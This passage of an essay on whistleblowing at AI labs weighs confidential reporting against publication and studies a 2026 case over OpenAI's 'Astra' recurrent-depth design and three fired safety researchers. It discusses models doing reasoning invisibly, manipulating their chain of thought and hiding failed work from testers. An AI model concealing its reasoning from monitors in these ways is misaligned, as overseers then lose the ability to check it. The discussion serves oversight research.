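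Evaluators face the same threat with smaller budgets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for publicly available models earlier in the year and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for protecting information. The strictest limits a secret to a small group of its staff, and having fewer readers lowers the chance of a leak, as in the calculation above.

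These cases are a reason to give even a trustworthy recipient only what it needs. An employee can send the warning first and offer the sensitive details once someone has been assigned to the case and can explain how the details will be stored. A regulator who wants to see a training method could inspect it at the lab, which avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen.

#### A government that wants to win

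A public official who keeps a secret may still want to use it, for example if a report describes a model's skill at hacking. The harm is then a race effect, which a duty of confidentiality doesn't prevent.

The employee can choose among recipients to some extent. A state attorney general has no military that might want the model, though California's attorney general can pass a report to the federal government. Some members of Congress want to slow AI development and others want to speed it up, so an employee who approaches a particular member is partly choosing which policy to support. A report that focuses on the danger rather than the model's abilities also gives an ambitious official less reason to pursue the technology.

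#### A company that chooses the outsiders

Evaluators can examine only what the company lets them see, and both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. OpenAI also vets individual members of Transluce's team. It has legitimate reasons to do so, because people who will handle valuable secrets need to be screened and conflicts of interest are common in a small field. But a company that can refuse a person, a subject or a conversation can steer an inquiry without breaking any agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers think the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definite finding.

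The same power can make an honest disclosure look like a leak. If only the company decides which outsiders are authorised, an employee who tells an evaluator slightly more than the agreement allows has technically disclosed confidential information to an unauthorised person. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers this autumn over information they had shared in connection with outside work, so the danger is practical.

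The evaluators have little protection themselves. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at an organisation such as METR may see that a lab has misrepresented its test results to a regulator, but the bill wouldn't protect them from retaliation because they aren't the lab's employees or contractors. The July amendments would also protect anyone a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public model or related safety information.

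GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a disagreement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published weeks before Apollo's own agreement with OpenAI, warned that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An evaluator may still be a suitable recipient for a warning the company is willing to have examined, but is a poor substitute for a regulator when the company itself is hiding the danger.

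### A checklist for judging a channel

An employee can test a channel by answering six questions before sending anything that would be harmful in public:

1. Does a law or signed agreement bind the recipient to secrecy, and does it cover this particular information?
2. Who else may receive the report, and would any of them want to use what it describes?
3. Can the recipient store it safely, or inspect the material without taking a copy?
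4. Does someone there understand the problem and have the power to do something about it?
5. When will the employee hear back, and who is next if no answer comes?
6. Can the company find out who reported, block the conversation or prevent the recipient from publishing its conclusion?

The answers depend on the secret as much as on the recipient. METR at Anthropic does well on most of these questions if the concern is that a model hid failed work from its testers. It fails the first question if the concern can't be explained without describing the model's architecture, because the agreement excludes that subject. The employee would then do better to ask a lawyer whether the lab has broken its published framework, since a breach could open the route to California's attorney general. If the secret is an unrepaired security hole that the lab's security team already knows about, an outside recipient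 needs to hear only that the hole exists and how long the lab has left it open.

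## Weighing the remaining harm against the value of the warning

Redaction and a confidential recipient can make a disclosure much less harmful, but some harm usually remains. An official may leak the report, or a rival may learn something even from a vague warning. Proportionality then requires the employee to judge whether the good the warning could do outweighs that harm.

Judges, human-rights organisations and philosophers have proposed tests for this judgement. They were mostly thinking of state secrets and ordinary corporate misconduct, so their tests need some adjustment for AI labs.

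### The Guja and Halet criteria

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. Iacob Guja, a press officer at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, complained to the court after losing his job. He had given the press evidence of apparent government interference in criminal justice. In *Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the judges found unanimously that his dismissal violated Article 10 and awarded him €10,000 plus costs. The office later dismissed him again, and he won a second time in 2018, according to *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a summary by the court's staff.

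The judges weighed six things in Guja's case:

1. whether he had another effective way to raise the problem;
2. the public interest in the information;
3. whether the information was authentic;
4. the harm to his employer;
5. whether he acted in good faith;
6. the severity of the punishment.

The court uses these criteria to decide whether a state was right to punish someone or to let an employer do so. An employee who has not yet spoken can use the first five.

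Raphaël Halet's case is closer to that of an AI lab employee because he worked for a private company, the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, which prepared tax returns for multinational companies. In 2012 a television programme used documents copied by an auditor to expose the very favourable tax agreements that PwC had obtained for its clients. Halet then contacted the journalist and handed over 16 more documents, 14 of them tax returns. PwC dismissed him. The Luxembourg courts accepted that the documents were authentic and that he had acted in good faith, but fined him €1,000. The appeal judges reasoned that he had added nothing essential or new to a debate already under way, so the damage to PwC outweighed the public interest.

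In *Case of Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Halet by twelve votes to five. The court pointed out that people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before the authorities act, and that ordinary taxpayers could understand a famous company's tax return much more easily than the complicated agreements revealed earlier. It awarded Halet €15,000 and most of his costs.

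Both courts asked what the disclosure added, which is also what the marginal gain measures for rivals and attackers. The Luxembourg judges underestimated this because they looked at whether the subject was new. An AI lab employee can make the same mistake by assuming that a warning about deceptive models is pointless because everyone has heard of the problem. A test result from a particular lab could still persuade a regulator who had found the general warnings too abstract.

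#### What the Halet judgment changed

In Guja, the court weighed the public interest against harm to the employer. In Halet's case, the judges decided that all harm from a disclosure should count, including harm to other people and to the public. They considered the damage to PwC's reputation, the interests of its clients, and the public interest in preventing theft and preserving professional secrecy. This change matters for AI lab secrets because the worst harm from a leak may fall on people who never dealt with the company.

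The European Court of Human Rights also ranked the kinds of information that can justify a disclosure. The public interest is usually strongest when the information concerns unlawful acts. It is weaker for conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and weaker still for matters that only cause debate about whether the public is being harmed. Evidence that a lab broke its published safety framework in California would be in the strongest category. Evidence that a lab lawfully released a model it knew to be dangerous would probably be in the middle one, although the judges accepted that legal conduct can matter a great deal.

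Employees should normally report internally first, but the judges allow exceptions, such as when the internal channel doesn't work or would expose the employee to retaliation. They also accepted that Halet had no reason to complain to his superiors about lawful work that was PwC's normal business. An AI lab employee who objects to an approved plan is in a similar position, since the managers already know about it. But Halet disclosed tax returns, which nobody could use to build a weapon or a better model. When the secrets are more dangerous, a regulator may still be a better first recipient than a journalist.

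Employees must also check their facts as far as they can, though they don't lose protection just because they turn out to be wrong. The court's summary describes a doctor in Liechtenstein who acted in good faith but lost his case after accusing a colleague of euthanasia without checking properly.

Four of the five dissenting judges objected mainly to the weakest category of public interest. They thought that almost anything could cause a debate and that potential whistleblowers would face difficult choices with uncertain outcomes. They have a point, because the majority listed the competing interests and announced that the public interest outweighed the rest without explaining how much weight each one had.

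The Convention doesn't help an employee in San Francisco, because the United States isn't a party to it. Britain is a party, so the court's approach matters more to staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. In a 2024 Armenian case that may also interest them, the court found a violation after a private chemical factory dismissed a senior researcher for revealing sensitive information about it to a journalist, although the judges didn't treat him as a whistleblower.

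### The Tshwane Principles

The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), usually called the Tshwane Principles, are non-binding recommendations to governments about state secrets. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative, which coordinated the work, 22 organisations and academic centres drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries.

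The drafters would protect a public servant who reveals classified information about wrongdoing to the public if three conditions hold. The public servant must first have tried an internal or independent body without an adequate response, or have a good reason not to, such as an imminent danger to life. They must reveal only what is reasonably necessary. They must also reasonably believe that the public interest in the information outweighs the harm to the public interest from revealing it. Wrongdoing includes dangers to public health and safety, even if no crime was committed.

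Under the test of reasonable belief, the person must actually believe that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm, and that belief must be reasonable. If anyone disputes whether it is reasonable, a court decides. A disclosure that fails this test can still qualify for a public-interest defence, under which the court itself weighs the benefits against the harm.

The drafters also placed the burden of proof on those who want secrecy. A government that withholds information has to show, not just assert, a real and identifiable risk of significant harm. It should also consider whether reasonable spending could reduce that harm. A company can't invoke national security unless a public authority responsible for national security has confirmed the claim. If governments adopted that rule for AI, OpenAI's statement that guarding its technology is a matter of national importance would need such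 confirmation before it counted as a national-security reason for withholding information.

Most AI lab employees wouldn't get the protection that the Tshwane Principles recommend. It covers public servants, government contractors and people at private bodies that perform public functions or rely on substantial public funds, and only for that part of their work. Someone who adapts a model for an intelligence agency might qualify, but a colleague who tests the same lab's commercial models probably wouldn't.

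### Philosophers' conditions

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar considers when officials may break the law to expose state secrets. He thinks the disclosure should reveal wrongdoing, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and not do disproportionate harm to national security. The official should also reveal no more than necessary and be willing to be named. Sagar worries that officials who see only part of a programme may misjudge it, and that anonymous leakers can hide selfish or partisan motives. If the public knows who leaked a secret, it can judge that person's reasons.

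Candice Delmas allows leaks about a wider range of subjects, including policies that citizens ought to know about and debate even if the government has done nothing clearly wrong. But she describes leaking state secrets as a kind of political vigilantism, because the leaker takes over a decision that the state gave to someone else. Her condition that leakers minimise harm is more about precautions than about how much harm is acceptable.

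Eric Boot asks whether the disclosure serves the public interest, whether the leaker tried less drastic means first, and whether they took care to limit the harm. He has also argued for a legal public-interest defence, which would let a court examine the leaker's judgement afterwards.

| Test | Harm that counts | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Guja* | Harm to the employer, including lost public confidence | National courts, then the European court |
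| *Halet* | All harmful effects, including those on customers and the public | National courts, then the European court |
| Tshwane Principles | Harm to the public interest, but not a government's embarrassment | The person disclosing, if the belief is reasonable; a court if anyone disputes it |
| Sagar | Disproportionate harm to national security | The public, which should know who disclosed the secret |
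| Delmas | Harm to people that careful precautions could prevent | The whistleblower, who takes on a power that belongs to others |
| Boot | Harm to the public interest and to innocent people | The whistleblower, then a court |

The table shows a disagreement about whether damage to reputation counts as harm. In Guja's case, the European judges counted lost confidence in the prosecutor's office as harm, though they found that the public interest outweighed it. The Tshwane Principles treat a government's embarrassment as irrelevant. The second view makes more sense for an AI lab, because a company shouldn't be able to justify hiding a danger by saying that disclosure would hurt its reputation.

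Sagar's requirement that leakers be named conflicts with the anonymity that many employees need. A confidential report can partly resolve the conflict, since a regulator can know who made it and consider the person's motives without telling the company. All these approaches leave the first judgement to the insider, because a court or the public can only review a disclosure after it happens.

### A worked example

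The tests list what to weigh but not how to weigh it. The literature on information hazards doesn't fill this gap, since Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm and deliberately didn't compare the harm with the benefits. Showing that a fact is an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to disclose it. A rough calculation can show what the decision depends on.

Suppose an employee knows of a danger at a lab and must choose between silence, full public disclosure and a confidential report to a regulator. Every number in the table is an assumption.

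| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the danger causes a disaster if nobody acts | 1% |
| Reduction in that chance if someone heeds the warning | Half, or 0.5 percentage points |
| Chance that people heed a public disclosure | 10% |
| Chance that the regulator acts on a confidential report | 6% |
| Lead that a careful lab loses because of public disclosure | 1.5 months |
| Added risk of disaster for each month of lost lead | 0.02 percentage points |
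| Harm from a confidential report, compared with public disclosure | One tenth |

The 1.5 months come from the earlier estimate for a leaked insight worth a year of algorithmic progress. The next input converts lost months into risk, on the theory that a careful lab with a smaller lead has less time for safety work.

Public disclosure has a 10% chance of reducing the risk by 0.5 points, which is worth 0.05 points on average. The lost lead adds 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03 points of risk, so the net gain is 0.02 points. The confidential report is worth 6% of 0.5 points, or 0.03, and adds only 0.003 points of risk, so its net gain is 0.027 points.

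Even reductions this small may matter if the disaster is large. If it would kill 100,000 people, which is another assumption, a reduction of 0.027 percentage points would save 27 lives on average, and one of 0.02 points would save 20.

The ranking of the options depends heavily on how likely the regulator is to act. If that probability is p, the confidential report has a net gain of 0.5p − 0.003 points, which equals the 0.02 points from public disclosure when p is 4.6%. Below that, public disclosure is better. An employee who guessed 6% might easily lower it to 4% after learning that the regulator has no technical staff, which would change the decision.

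#### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All gains are in percentage points of risk avoided, compared with silence.

| Change | Public disclosure | Confidential report | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.027 | Confidential |
| The regulator has a 4% chance of acting | 0.020 | 0.017 | Public |
| The danger is half as likely (0.5%) | −0.005 | 0.012 | Confidential |
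| The danger is twice as likely (2%) | 0.070 | 0.057 | Public |
| Public disclosure costs a quarter of a month | 0.045 | 0.030 | Public |
| Each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk | −0.100 | 0.015 | Confidential |

The confidential report is better than silence in every row, while public disclosure is worse than silence in two. With the original inputs, a confidential report is worthwhile if the regulator has at least a 0.6% chance of acting, whereas public disclosure needs a 6% chance of success.

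Redaction can also change how the options rank. Suppose the employee publishes only the danger and leaves out the training method. The warning might be less convincing, with an 8% chance of success, but the lab would lose only a quarter of a month. The warning's net gain would be 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.035 points, which is better than either option in the original example. Most warnings would resemble this one more than they resemble full disclosure, so the original example makes silence look better than it usually would.

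The employee can also report confidentially first and go public only if the regulator does nothing. If waiting does no harm and a public warning still has a 10% chance of helping, the expected gain is 0.027 + 0.94 × 0.02, or about 0.046 points, more than twice as much as going public at once. But if the lab finishes its training run before it is clear that the regulator won't act, the chance that a public warning helps may fall below the 6% needed to justify it. The regulator's refusal may also be a sign that the warning is weaker than the employee thought.

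Silence can be the best choice when even a confidential report could do grave harm. Suppose the employee can't explain the danger without including a recipe for a biological weapon. There is a 5% chance that the report leaks to criminals, which would raise the risk of a disaster by one percentage point. The expected harm is 0.05 points, which is more than the 0.03 points of benefit. The employee should report only that the model helps people make biological weapons, or let a cleared expert test it at the lab. If neither is possible, the employee should say nothing about the danger.

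### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation so far concerns one employee, but many people at a lab may know the same secret, and any of them can disclose it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best, even if everyone means well. Those who act tend to have overestimated the benefits or underestimated the harm.

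Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose ten insiders know a secret that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that disclosure is good, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one discloses it. With thirty insiders, the chance is 96%.

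Real mistakes are rarely independent, because colleagues read the same memos and talk to each other. If all ten always made the same mistake together, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would be only 10%. But their agreement is also less reassuring, because all ten may be relying on the same misleading memo.

#### Consulting, deferring and taking reversible steps

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives leaks about weapons technology as an example in its entry on the unilateralist's curse. The entry lists three remedies: a group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, its members can discuss the matter before anyone acts, or each can defer to the others.

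Consulting others helps a great deal if they judge independently. If ten insiders each waited to disclose until another of them separately agreed, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would fall from 65% to about 26%. An outside lawyer or expert is more likely than a colleague to notice a mistake that the whole company shares. But consulting also spreads the secret, so the employee should describe the problem in general terms wherever possible.

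Deferring is harder because the employee has to choose whom to trust. Colleagues' silence is evidence that disclosure is a bad idea only if they considered the question and felt free to speak. Someone who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement, or who would lose valuable shares by speaking, may stay silent whatever they think. Deferring to a regulator or another body that can investigate usually makes more sense than counting silent colleagues as votes against disclosure.

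An employee can also report to a regulator first and leave publication for later, because the report is reversible. If the alarm is mistaken, the regulator can correct it before it does much harm.

#### The case against conformity

The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the idea of the curse, pointing out that societies already discourage people from acting alone, through loyalty, conformity, lawsuits and prison. According to the post, Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether a general rule of conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. Important progress often came from people whose contemporaries were hostile to them. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledged that the rule might have required Galileo to obey the Church.

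Both versions of the argument also assume that everyone is acting for the common good. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that this was hardly true of the Pentagon Papers, because many of the people who kept them secret had been involved in the actions the papers exposed. The same problem arises at AI labs to the extent that the people who know about a danger helped create it or profit from it.

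These criticisms are stronger against a general rule than against applying it to the most dangerous secrets. Dissidents such as Ellsberg gave the public facts to argue about. Publishing a model's weights gives anyone who downloads them a working tool, and public debate can't undo that. An insider should therefore require more agreement before disclosing a dangerous method than before disclosing a broken promise.

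#### When one manager can suppress a warning

The same arithmetic applies to people who can block a warning. Suppose a sound warning has to pass five managers, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly stopping it. The chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Requiring everyone's agreement reduces wrongful disclosures but also suppresses more warnings that people need to hear.

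A second, independent route makes it much harder for one person to suppress a warning. If the employee can also report through another chain of five people, the chance that both chains block the warning is about 17%. The Tshwane Principles let public servants go to an independent oversight body without reporting internally first. A lab could likewise let staff contact a regulator or a board member directly, while strictly limiting who may publish technical details. Extra confidential routes add little risk of a harmful leak.

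Both problems can occur at the same lab. An alarmed engineer may publish a harmless secret as if it were catastrophic, while a manager stops a serious warning from reaching the board.

### Objections to weighing harms and benefits

#### The numbers are guesses

Nobody knows whether a danger has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and someone who wants a particular answer can find inputs that produce it. The calculation is most useful for finding which inputs would change the decision. In the example, the employee only needs to know whether the regulator's chance of acting is above or below about 4.6%. If that is unclear, it may be worth spending a week finding out about the regulator before choosing.

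Employees can also guard against choosing estimates that favour the conclusion they want by writing the estimates down before calculating, and by asking someone who disagrees with them for a second set. If both sets lead to the same choice, the uncertainty matters less. People who refuse to use numbers still have to make the same comparison, and their assumptions are harder to criticise. The European Court of Human Rights faulted the Luxembourg judges for asserting in general terms that the damage to PwC outweighed the public interest, without establishing how large the damage was or explaining why it weighed more.

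#### Alarm and pay distort an insider's judgement

An employee who has worried about AI for years may overestimate the danger, and one who holds valuable shares may underestimate it. In the example, an alarmed employee who thinks the risk is 1% when it is really 0.5% does harm by going public but does good by reporting confidentially. An employee who mistakes a 2% risk for 1% because of their pay will report confidentially when public disclosure would have been better. So the confidential route is fairly safe for someone who may be too alarmed, while a well-paid insider should worry about being too patient.

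The legal tests differ on whether such motives matter. The European judges ask whether the employee acted for personal gain or out of a grievance, and they refused to treat a British prison officer as a whistleblower because he had sold information to a journalist. The Tshwane Principles treat motives as irrelevant unless the person knew the disclosure was false. The Tshwane view seems right for deciding whether to disclose, because a true warning is equally useful to the public whatever the motive behind it, though a motive can be a reason to check the facts again.

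#### Race effects are too uncertain to count

Nobody can be sure whether a disclosure will speed up or slow down a race, but leaving race effects out for that reason amounts to assuming that they average zero. That assumption is reasonable if an increase and a decrease in risk are equally likely and equally large, but it shouldn't be automatic.

An employee can work out how large the race effect must be to change the decision. In the example, public disclosure is worse than silence if its average race effect raises risk by more than 0.02 points, and better than the confidential report if that effect lowers risk by more than 0.007 points. Race effects can therefore easily change the choice between public disclosure and a confidential report, but they hardly affect the case for a confidential report over silence, provided that the regulator doesn't try to join the race.

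#### Silence has victims too

In the example, an employee who says nothing gives up an average of 27 lives that a confidential report would have saved. People discussing disclosure often overlook this kind of loss because they treat silence as the safe option, as if the employee were responsible only for the harm a disclosure causes. We can't name the people who would die because of the silence or those who would die because of a leak.

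Some philosophers would answer that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a disclosure is justified only if its benefit is clearly greater than its harm. This is a good reason not to rely on a very small net gain, especially since the employee would also be breaking a promise. The reason is weaker when the harm would come through a thief or a reckless rival, who would share the blame. It is weaker still when the employee helped build the dangerous model, because any harm the model did after they stayed silent would be partly their own doing.

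### If only rankings can be trusted

An employee may be able to judge only which of two routes is more harmful or more likely to work, but that is enough to settle several choices. If two versions of a warning are equally convincing, the one that reveals less is better, so the employee should remove any technical detail that makes no difference to the reader. If a regulator is at least as likely as the public to act, a confidential report is better than publication because it does less harm. If waiting does no harm, the employee should report before publishing.

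Rankings are also enough to choose between speaking and silence in some cases. If a warning would give recipients nothing dangerous and the race effect isn't harmful, any chance of preventing a disaster makes speaking better, leaving aside the broken promise and the risk to the employee's job. Silence is better if nobody could act on the warning and someone could misuse it.

In the original example, public disclosure is more likely to work than a confidential report but also more harmful, so ranking the options by likelihood and harm can't settle the choice. The employee has to decide whether the extra chance of success is worth the extra harm. That requires at least rough estimates, such as whether a report to the regulator is about as likely to work as public disclosure or only a tenth as likely. An employee who can't estimate even that can still report confidentially first, as long as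 there is time to publish later.

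## A test case: the report on OpenAI's Astra architecture and the dismissals that followed

In September 2026 a news site revealed a secret about the design of OpenAI's model Astra. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak inquiry. The researchers deny leaking anything, and the site's source is not publicly known. The secret was commercially valuable and relevant to safety, so the case raises most of the questions an insider would face.

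### How recurrent depth works

Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model's depth limits how far it can get in a single pass, so on a hard problem it has to write a partial result in its chain of thought, read it back and continue from there. These written steps let people monitor its reasoning.

Recurrent depth, another name for the looped design described earlier, lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a 100-layer model that runs through its layers twice, which might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory, making it cheaper to run. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep the design secret. But the extra passes leave no text, which makes it harder to check the model for signs of deception as well as harder for rivals to distill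 it.

How much harder monitoring becomes depends on the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is not inherently harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. Critics worried more that developers might keep adding loops, since this is an easy way to make a model smarter, until a model did nearly all its reasoning in a form nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese".

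### From a joint warning to a news report

People on both sides of the later dispute agreed about this danger in July 2025. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the readability of models' reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Tomek Korbak was then at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, and their co-authors included Jasmine Wang, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper asked developers to test monitorability in a standard way, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

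Korbak, Balesni and Wang were all working at OpenAI by the summer of 2026. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak 2025) had already listed a shift towards reasoning inside the network as one of four threats to monitoring. That warning revealed no company's secrets, because anyone could know that a lab might build such a model, though not whether one had.

In the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build more opaque models. Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. According to the Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Pachocki. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

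On 1 September the tech news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. The article said the technique had improved the model's performance but would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. It also said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

The first reactions were alarmed. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

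Pachocki replied on 2 September, "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." He made the comparison with GPT-4's depth discussed earlier, and said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture changes. Korbak and Balesni, two of the people OpenAI dismissed a month later, soon made similar public statements, which helped to calm the alarm.

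Four days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. First, models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing anything. He wanted safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce on every developer.

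### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

Within weeks of the report, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

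The researchers say OpenAI never put its reasons in writing. They also describe being given different ones.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | He had communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was part of his job |
| Mikita Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
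| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI said publicly that it dismissed the three for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company later referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It insisted that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Its statements did not identify the information. A spokeswoman also told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what she had done wrong.

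Balesni says OpenAI's investigators told him they suspected Greenblatt of being the source. Greenblatt denies being the source and says he never shares confidential information with reporters. Redwood Research and METR, which has since hired him, say they take confidentiality seriously. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers also deny being the source.

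Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has seen messages and logs that the public hasn't, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But OpenAI has shown no evidence, and the researchers' accounts of what they heard don't point to a single offence. Understanding AI notes that a company that had retaliated would have a strong incentive to deny it, but an employee who had broken the rules would also have a strong incentive to deny doing so. Even if the three did break a policy, that wouldn't show that any of them spoke to The Information.

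#### Which contacts OpenAI had authorised

OpenAI approved some of the contact with outsiders. It let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR hired Greenblatt to help interpret the agents' logs, so Korbak had a professional reason to talk to him. Korbak says the two of them used both Signal and OpenAI's Slack. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his monitorability proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

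But permission to talk to someone doesn't settle what an employee may tell them or which app to use. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal, and that this wasn't its only reason for the dismissals. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak had argued internally that METR would get too little access. Two people on the same project could easily have understood the permission differently.

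Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect a conversation from anyone who later steals the phone, but they destroy evidence that might clear an employee accused of leaking. Someone in Korbak's position would have been safer with written permission that named the person, the subjects and the app, and with messages the company could check.

### The October letter and OpenAI's reply

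The researchers published an open letter on 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They said they had acted within the company's norms at the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, and not to pursue developments that make models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety.

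They also wrote that OpenAI staff used to disagree openly and consult independent safety organisations but now seemed afraid to do so. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang thought the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next.

OpenAI answered the next day. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It said it forgave good-faith mistakes and many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety groups. It also agreed with the letter that keeping frontier models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

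Fear among OpenAI's staff is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from three people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. Employees who don't know what the offence was can't be sure they haven't committed it, so an unexplained dismissal can deter more people than an explained one. OpenAI could reduce this effect without revealing any secret by saying whether the offence concerned the information shared, the recipient or the app used.

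The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. All three writers help AI whistleblowers. OpenAI would answer that authorised sharing is different from what it punished. The evaluator contracts it announced in November brought more formal rules, which Korbak had asked for, but let OpenAI control whom evaluators could talk to.

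### What rivals learned from the report

Rivals could already read about looped models, so the article mainly gave them a reason to think the method works at scale. According to The Information, the 2025 paper on monitorability had cited research on a method similar to Astra's.

The earlier estimate of less than three weeks was for a rival that might have missed the idea. Suppose instead a one-in-five chance that a leading rival knew of the method, had dismissed it and changed its mind because of the article. If the method halves the computing power needed, the low end of the savings Kahn reports, the rival's expected gain is 0.2 × 3.1 = 0.62 months, or about 19 days. OpenAI had limited the looping, so its saving may have been much smaller. If efficiency rose by only 20%, the same calculation gives about five days.

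These figures leave out the harm that worried safety researchers most. A leaked training method usually makes a rival faster, but this one could also make the rival's models harder to monitor. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about OpenAI normalizing the technique, which would lead other companies to copy it and take it further. If the method is bad for safety, every company that adopts it adds to the danger, even if none gains on the others.

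OpenAI would have set much of that precedent without the article, because outsiders could examine the model. In the same week, OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with a model, reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. Greenblatt wrote on 3 September that Astra appeared to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Rivals would have learned about the decline within days even without the article. The article added a probable cause, though people still dispute how much of the decline it explains.

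#### The method and the alarm

The report spread both the method and the alarm, but the alarm probably had the larger effect. Competent engineers learn little from the name of a published technique, but the belief that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning could have led other companies to drop their own restraint. Pachocki said he feared this race. The missile race of the 1950s involved a similar mistake about a rival's position.

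Accurate information seems to have helped. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the news very bad if true, but after Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 he said the design was less bad than he had assumed. Pachocki had to reveal more about Astra to make that correction. It is unknown whether any rival looped its models more heavily because of the article, and evidence from a new training run would take months to appear.

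The alarm also led to calls for restraint. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and nine days after the article, Redwood published its proposal for reporting models' depth. But Greenblatt and Balesni had both been drafting similar ideas before the article appeared, and the Hugging Face attack had already made people nervous. The article may still have brought those ideas a larger audience.

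### Whether a measure could have carried the warning

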